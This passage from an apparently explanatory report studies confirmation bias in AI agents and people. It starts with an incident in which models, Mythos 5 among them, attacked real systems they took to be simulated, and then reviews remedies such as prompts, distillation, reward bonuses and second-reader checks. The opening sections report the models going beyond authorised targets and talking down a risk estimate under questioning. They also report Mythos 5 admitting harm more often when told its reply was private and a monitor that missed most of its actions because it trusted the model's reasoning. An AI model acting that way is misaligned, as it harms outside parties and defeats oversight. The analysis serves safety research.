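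In one exchange, Mythos 5 put the probability that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was proceeding in that case, it lowered the figure to between 1% and 2%, though the question contained no new evidence about the target. Across similar exchanges in which the model had admitted some risk, it returned to claiming certainty in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled down its actions in only 7%.

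Anthropic also altered the evidence in the logs and let the models continue from there:

| Model | Change to the log | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the internet was real | It wrote that the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from 11%, but acted outside the exercise about as often as before (roughly 45%). |
| Mythos 5 | Added a plain statement that the host was on the public internet | It never uploaded the software by the original route. In 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. |
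| Research model | Replaced the real company's name with an invented one | It never backed off, compared with 5.5% before. |
| Research model | Began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real | It backed off every time. |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record of a long-established business | It engaged the real site in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% before. |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | It engaged the site in 23% of reruns, mostly just reading from it. |

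The research model fits expectancy error best, because it stopped only when it took its target to be real. But its reasoning also seems to have been biased toward continuing. When asked whether it would proceed if it knew for certain the target was real, it answered no 225 times out of 300. In 210 of those cases it carried on anyway, usually arguing that its targets were simulated or narrowing what it planned to do. When the instructions let it abandon a broken task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of discovering that its original target was gone.

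Opus 4.7 made a different mistake: it accepted that the company was real but assumed it was allowed to target anything it could reach from the exercise. More evidence that the company was real therefore hardly changed its behaviour, whereas evidence about permission did. It questioned the assumption unprompted in only 1.5% of reruns, though it had the information to correct it. When the researchers asked who exactly had given permission, it always conceded that nobody had.

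Mythos 5 is the hardest to classify. Anthropic infers from the edited logs that awareness of possible harm wasn't enough to deter it. That would come close to knowingly disregarding the harm, but the evidence is less clear than the jump from 11% to 88% suggests. When the researchers ended these reruns with a question about real-world impact, only 17% of answers acknowledged any, compared with 10% without the added signs, and the error bars overlapped. The signs may have led the model to mention a possibility it still considered remote. If so, we wouldn't expect its actions to change much. The plain statement did stop it from uploading the software as planned, so it didn't completely disregard whether its targets were real.

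Mythos 5's behavior is better described as reckless than as a pure misreading or as harm done with full understanding. It raised the possibility that the situation was real, dismissed it on poor grounds, and went ahead without a proper check. Even if 5% had been a fair estimate of the chance of attacking strangers, that risk was reason enough to stop.

Mythos 5's own recent activity also seems to have made it more likely to continue. A reminder to stay within the task stopped it in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder. The other two models showed the same pattern, which resembles plan continuation error.

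### Comparison with accident investigations

These logs are much more complete than the records investigators had for the *Vincennes*. They contain every output the agent received, every action it took and the reasoning it wrote in between. Unlike with a ship's crew, investigators can also return an agent to the moment before a decision, change one fact and see what it does.

The reruns are limited because they keep the harmful actions the agent had already taken, which may make further ones more likely, and because another Claude model invents the tool outputs in the longer reruns. A simulated version built from scratch has a different problem, since an agent that calls it simulated is right. In Anthropic's version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. XenoSpectrum reports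 that Anthropic and AISI both found such an improvement but interpret it differently. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test.

Written reasoning is also less reliable than it looks. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when told that its reply was private, compared with 13% otherwise, so at least some of its answers depended on who would read them. Anthropic also looked for hidden doubts in the network's internal activity. One tool produces descriptions of that activity in words, and these indicated that the internet was real at 44 of the 234 steps where the model had called its surroundings simulated. But the descriptions are sometimes false, and Anthropic considers the result only weak evidence.

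An agent's reasoning can also mislead whoever investigates its actions. When Anthropic tested an automated monitor on the Mythos 5 log, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. It flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed. Anthropic's researchers made much the same mistake in July by taking Claude's account of its beliefs largely at face value.

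The organisations that investigated these incidents had also helped to cause them. The US Navy investigated its own ship in 1988, but the NTSB, which doesn't run an airline, investigates airline accidents in the United States. Anthropic trained the models, commissioned the exercises, chose which experiments to run and used its own models to search and grade the transcripts. In July, it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model, which suited its interests as the company selling the model. Its September account was much harsher, so self-investigation doesn't always produce a flattering answer. Irregular, which had left the internet connection open, still says the case of the matching name reveals nothing notable about any particular model's behaviour. AISI investigated a test it had designed, and it declined interview requests from Scientific American.

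Outside reviews could help, depending on their terms. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, with access to staff and to transcripts beyond those of the incidents. AISI also planned a review by METR. In a separate case, OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and OpenAI (2026) brought in METR and Redwood Research, another research group, to assess the models' behaviour. But outside reviewers don't always control what they publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, though it removed nothing.

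The reports contain little about the cases that went well. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but most of those agents may never have encountered a real system. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) in AISI's test, where internet access was open from the start. To work out how often agents misjudge reality, investigators would also need to count the runs in which an agent reached a real system, recognised it as real and left it alone.

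## Trials of ways to reduce the error

In Anthropic's reruns, a reminder to stay within the task usually stopped Mythos 5 if it was the last thing the model had read. Researchers have tried many other remedies, first on people and more recently on models. Some change which evidence a person or agent looks for, some change how they interpret it, and others make it easier for them to admit doubt.

### Opposites, surprises and better displays

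The clearest measurements on people come from Wason's number puzzle, in which most people guess a rule that is too narrow and then test only triples that fit their guess. Branchini, Burro and Bianchi (2023), in *Training People to Think in Opposites Facilitates the Falsification Process*, trained people to "think in opposites" while working on the puzzle. The trained group found the correct rule more often and sooner than an untrained group. But the training also made people list the features of the first triple (2, 4, 6), which might have helped by itself.

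Branchini, Bianchi and Burro (2025), in *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task*, separated the two explanations with 180 people in three equal groups. One group had no training. The second learned to list the features of the first triple and to test new triples that shared them. The third also wrote down the opposite of each feature and tested a triple with that opposite, such as odd numbers instead of even ones. With three chances to announce the rule, 78% of the third group found it, compared with 38% of those who only listed features and 37% of the untrained group.

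People trained in opposites tested fewer triples before each announcement than untrained people, so persistence doesn't explain their success. They tried more descending triples, such as 6, 4, 2, but these can't refute the popular guess "goes up by two", because they break both that guess and the true rule. A triple with uneven gaps, such as 2, 4, 7, would refute it, but the three groups tried those about equally often. The training therefore seems to have worked mainly by making people notice that the order of the numbers mattered. It might help less with problems where testing the opposite of an obvious feature reveals little.

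Telling people to look for failures has worked less reliably. In experiments that Branchini and colleagues review, Gorman's team asked people to test cases that they expected to break the rule. This helped in a card game but not in the original number puzzle. Rossi's team instead made people's expectations fail by presenting 2, 4, 6 as a triple that broke the hidden rule, which was "decreasing numbers". Participants often guessed "increasing odd numbers", tried triples such as 3, 5, 7 and were told "no". They received more than four times as many negative answers as people in the standard version, and more than half found the rule at the first attempt. This is one puzzle, so the result doesn't establish that a surprise makes people quicker to doubt their next guess.

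*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes a prototype display that the US Navy developed in the research programme that followed the *Vincennes* shooting. In earlier simulated missions with existing equipment, experienced officers had mixed up track numbers, remembered climbing aircraft as descending, and kept their first assessment of a threat regardless of new information. The researchers knew from the *Vincennes* to look for these errors.

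The prototype left the decisions to the officers and changed how they saw the data:

- An arrow beside each aircraft's data showed whether it was climbing or descending.
- A side view plotted its altitude and distance from the ship over time.
- Another panel listed the evidence for and against the current assessment, and what an officer had to assume in order to accept it.

Eight expert teams each ran two simulated missions with an earlier version of this display and two without it. With the display, they identified more of the critical contacts early and midway through a mission and took more of the required defensive actions in time. They also needed to ask one another less about speed and altitude.

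However, Morrison and colleagues did not measure how often teams misidentified an aircraft, and defending the ship sooner would not have saved Flight 655. Teams used the displays of altitude and basic data more than the panel of evidence for and against, which most directly addresses confirmation bias. The researchers also couldn't measure how much each part contributed.

### Prompts that ask for opposites or for a second rule

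Jhaveri and colleagues turned two of the human remedies into prompts for language models. In one, Think-in-Opposites, they ask the model to pick one property of the triple it has just tested and build a new triple with the opposite property. After 9, 6, 3, for example, the model might pick "descending" and try 3, 6, 9.

The Dual-Goal prompt asks the model to find two rules with invented names. The DAX rule is the hidden rule, and the MED rule covers every triple that breaks it. The model states a guess for each rule, proposes a triple, and receives "DAX" or "MED" instead of "yes" or "no". These answers contain the same information, but a triple that breaks the hidden rule is now an example of something the model is looking for. A habit of positive testing can therefore lead it to useful tests.

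In people, this works well only with a suitable example of MED. About 75% solved the puzzle when the experimenter offered 6, 4, 2 as an example, but only about 20% did so with 4, 4, 4.

The table averages the models' success rates under each prompt:

| | Wason's instructions | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models with reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five models without reasoning | 19% | 25% | 13% |

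The published improvement from 42% to 56% is an average across both prompts for only the models with reasoning. Their gains varied. Think-in-Opposites raised Qwen3-32B from 41% to 61%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro only from 73% to 78%. Without reasoning, Qwen3-32B fell from 33% to 10% under Dual-Goal, and it found the rule only in games where its first guess was right. Keeping track of two rules may have been too much for a model that couldn't work through them in writing.

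The prompts usually led models to test more triples that didn't fit their guess, but this can't explain every gain. With Think-in-Opposites, QwQ-32B's score rose from 50% to 59% while its ratio of incompatible to compatible tests hardly changed. Some models also wrote much more reasoning per turn under the new prompts, which may itself have helped.

Results were similarly mixed in the blicket test, where the model must work out which objects switch on a machine. Think-in-Opposites raised the average for five models with reasoning from 52% to 62%, mostly because Qwen3-32B rose from 57% to 86%. Two of the four models without reasoning did worse with it.

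### Smaller changes to the prompt

In Kraishan's test, telling models to restate every number before answering lowered the average anchoring score by only 0.015, from 0.163. On an 11-point scale, this is about a seventh of one step. The score fell in five of the seven models, but with only five scenarios the result could be chance (p = 0.057).

Giving agents an explicit way to admit ignorance helped more. When Zhang and Li deleted the evidence for the official answer, Claude agents gave that answer less than half as often if they had the option "the provided data are insufficient". Their accuracy on intact data stayed the same. The option didn't help when the researchers reversed the evidence, because the data then supported a different answer. It lets an agent express a doubt it already has but doesn't change how the agent reads the data.

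Mehta and Datta tried the opposite approach and told an agent at its third step to commit to a reasoning strategy. The length of its runs varied 28% less than when it received an irrelevant instruction of the same length. Compared with the standard agent, the reduction was 15% and no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Accuracy was 90.8% with the commitment prompt and 92.3% without it. Mehta and Datta don't recommend the prompt for general use, because it can reinforce a wrong interpretation.

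People's estimates can improve when they make several and average them. In November 2026, Jhang found that asking models to do the same had mixed effects on bias. The prompt asked for five estimates with weights in a single answer, and the weighted average was the final estimate. Qwen3-8B's anchoring index for random numbers fell from about 0.95 to 0.34, but gpt-oss-120b's rose from 0.04 to 0.20.

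Only one of 45 tests planned in advance showed an effect clearly larger than the threshold for practical importance, and that effect was harmful. A model that learns an event has happened should give it a probability near 100%, but asking gpt-oss-120b for five estimates moved its answers about 11 points further from 100%. A similar shift would leave an agent too unsure about an event that a log had just confirmed.

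A pilot in the same work had more promising results with a prompt that asked GPT-4o-mini to focus on how the evidence should change the starting probability. The model's average error on Bayes' rule problems told as stories was 6.4 percentage points with this prompt, compared with 10.9 for a direct answer and 19.3 for five free estimates. Each condition had only four problems.

### Training a model to test differently

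A prompt works only while it is in the context. Jhaveri and colleagues therefore also trained the habit into models through distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's output. The teacher can be a larger model, or the same model with a better prompt. The method has four steps:

1. The teacher plays 1,600 number games with the Think-in-Opposites prompt.
2. The researchers keep all 45 test turns from every game, including games the teacher lost. This gives 72,000 examples, each with the conversation so far and the teacher's next response, including its reasoning.
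3. In each example, they replace the Think-in-Opposites instruction with the ordinary one.
4. They train the student to reproduce the teacher's response token by token.

The student never sees the special instruction, so it learns to test this way by default. The examples also omit the turns in which the teacher states its guess, so the student mainly learns how to test, not which rules to name.

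The trained models did better on games with new rules. Models trained on their own Think-in-Opposites games did about as well as they had with the prompt. Qwen3-8B gained most when it learned from Qwen3-32B using the prompt, which almost tripled its success rate from 21%. The trained models lost at most 2% on simple mathematics problems, which tested for side effects.

The habit also transferred to the blicket test, where models trained only on number games improved, though less than models given the Think-in-Opposites prompt during the test.

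The researchers then gave the models hard mathematics problems. After each wrong answer, they told the model it was wrong and let it try again, up to five times. The trained Qwen3-8B eventually solved 60% of one competition's problems, compared with 33% for the original model, or 18 problems instead of 10 if the set had the competition's usual 30. On a second set, the trained model solved 40% and the original 30%. Qwen3-32B improved by only a few percentage points, which could be chance.

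Trying a new approach after being told an answer is wrong is easier than noticing the error unprompted. The retries are therefore better evidence that training can help a model abandon an answer it has been told is wrong than that training can help it recognize a wrong answer by itself.

### Rewarding confidence that grows

Gai and colleagues aimed at an earlier stage, when a model settles on an answer while reasoning. They changed reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several solutions to a problem and training makes the better ones more likely. Their version works like this:

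1. The model writes a group of solutions. Each receives a score that depends on how it compares with the rest of the group.
2. The researchers cut each solution at 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length, and force ten answers at each point.
3. They record the share of forced answers that are correct at each point.
4. They add a bonus to the solution's score, in proportion to the earlier premature-confidence score with its sign reversed. The weights now rise evenly from −0.5 at the start to 0.5 at the end.
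5. Training then makes solutions with high total scores more likely.

If the shares for one solution are 0, 0, 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 and 1, its bonus is 0.5 + 0.27 + 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.81. A solution whose forced answers are correct from the beginning gets no bonus, because the weights cancel out. It is not penalised, although the method is described as penalising early confidence.

The effect on accuracy varied widely:

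| Task | Model size (parameters) | Ordinary training | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy number puzzles | 3 billion | 79.2% | 81.4% |
| Hard number puzzles | 3 billion | 19.1% | 61.1% |
| Science questions | 1.7 billion | 68.5% | 72.6% |
| Science questions | 4 billion | 73.9% | 76.8% |
| Science questions | 8 billion | 71.7% | 77.5% |
| Hard mathematics | 7 billion | 32.2% | 35.1% |

Part of the large gain on hard puzzles comes from rewarding partial progress rather than from discouraging early commitment. Even a wrong solution gets a bonus if its forced answers become correct for a while near the end. When Gai and colleagues gave the bonus only to solutions with a correct final answer, accuracy rose by 24 points instead of 42.

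The bonus also cut the share of hard-puzzle solutions with flawed reasoning from 93.5% to 45.5%. The share fell even among correct solutions, from 23.5% to 9.2%, so the improvement wasn't just a result of more correct answers.

In another test, the researchers put misleading hints into competition problems. The model trained with the bonus mentioned the hint in 22.2% of solutions, up from 15.2%. Mentioning the hint makes the reasoning easier for a supervisor to follow, but a model that mentions it may still be misled by it. As in most of these training tasks, no new evidence arrived while the model was working. A model can learn to build its confidence gradually and still explain away a log that contradicts its diagnosis.

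### Does a second reader catch the mistake?

People who deploy agents often rely on a human supervisor or a second model to catch errors. This works only if the checker doesn't make the same mistake. Suppose an agent and its checker each misread the evidence in 20% of cases. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong in 4% of cases. If the checker misreads 60% of the cases that the agent gets wrong, both are wrong in 12%.

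Models from different companies make some of the same mistakes. Anthropic and OpenAI models both attacked a real website because its name matched a fictional target's. In Zhang and Li's experiment, Claude and GPT agents followed reversed evidence at similar rates.

Zhang and Li also tested models as judges. Each judge read the question, the official answer and a shortened record of an agent's run, then scored the run. The researchers compared runs that followed reversed evidence with runs that didn't, and calculated how often the judge scored the run that followed the evidence higher. Random scoring would give 0.5. The result was 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.10 for GPT-5.6-Sol, so both usually preferred the run that ignored the evidence.

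The judges received the old answer as the correct one, and nobody told them that the data had changed, so their mistake came more from the answer key than from the agent. When Zhang and Li instead asked them to grade whether the answer followed from the evidence, the figure rose above 0.7. A supervisor who already "knows" the right diagnosis may likewise approve an agent's bad reasoning, and changing the supervisor's instructions may partly correct this.

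A checker that reads the agent's reasoning can also repeat the agent's misreading. Anthropic's automated monitor flagged far more of Mythos 5's actions when researchers withheld the model's reasoning from it. Withholding the reasoning would probably also cause more false alarms, since it can explain why an unusual action is legitimate.

Human supervisors face the same problem when an agent selects and summarises the evidence for them. Like Captain Rogers and the Patriot crews, they have formal control but receive the evidence after someone or something else has interpreted it.

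As a precaution, supervisors can look at the raw data and record their own view before reading the agent's conclusion. The face-matching study gives this limited support, because the confidence of people who first judged for themselves was somewhat informative. But the study used photographs of faces, not long records of an agent's work. An independent view also helps only if the supervisor acts on it, which Commander Carlson of the *Sides* did not do.

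Supervisors can't read every run, but the agent's own report may help them choose which ones to check. In Zhang and Li's experiment, agents claimed that the data fully supported their answer in 84% of the runs where they followed reversed evidence, compared with 13% of the runs where they kept the official answer. A supervisor could start with answers that the agent doesn't claim are fully supported.

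Mehta and Datta offer another signal, based on the internal states of three unfinished runs. It predicts fairly well which questions will lead to inconsistent behaviour, with a detection score of 0.81, where guessing would score 0.5. But it can't distinguish consistent errors from consistent successes, so reviewers who used it to choose what to check would tend to miss agents that had locked onto a mistake.

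### The risk of losing correct beliefs

A remedy that makes an agent doubt itself can also make it drop a correct diagnosis. This risk depends partly on the stage at which the remedy acts:

| Remedy | Stage | Risk to a correct belief |
|---|---|---|
| Think-in-Opposites, Dual-Goal, distillation | Choosing a test | Low if the agent reads the result properly, because a true belief should survive a fair test |
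| Clearer displays | Reading the evidence | Low, unless the display itself is wrong |
| Rewarding gradual confidence | Reasoning towards an answer | Unknown; the agent may delay a decision it could safely make at once |
| Restating the numbers | Making an estimate | Low, but the agent may discount a number that matters |
| Several estimates | Making an estimate | Moderate; one model became less sure of established facts |
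| "Insufficient data" option | Giving the answer | Low in the one test, where accuracy with intact data did not fall |
| Second reader | Reviewing the answer | High if the agent gives way to any objection |

The commitment prompt has the opposite effect, preserving both correct and incorrect beliefs. With this prompt, the agent still consistently got right 88 of the 89 questions that the standard agent consistently got right.

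Suppose p is the share of an agent's diagnoses that are right before any remedy. A remedy corrects a share f of the wrong ones, but also makes the agent drop a share d of the right ones. Accuracy improves only if

(1 − p) × f > p × d

If 90 of 100 diagnoses are right, a remedy that corrects half of the wrong ones and makes a tenth of the right ones wrong gains five correct diagnoses and loses nine. To be worthwhile, it would have to correct a share of the wrong diagnoses more than nine times as large as the share of right ones it spoils. The same remedy would clearly help an agent that was right only half the time, so results from weak models on difficult puzzles may not carry over to strong agents on routine work.

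Most of these trials can't be used to estimate d. In the number games, a model lost nothing by dropping the right rule after stating it. In the mathematics test, the researchers challenged only wrong answers. They could measure the risk by also telling the model that some of its correct answers were wrong, then counting how many it gave up. The earlier advice experiments suggest that it could give up many. A second reader might do less damage by showing the agent the log line that doesn't fit its diagnosis than by just saying the diagnosis is wrong.
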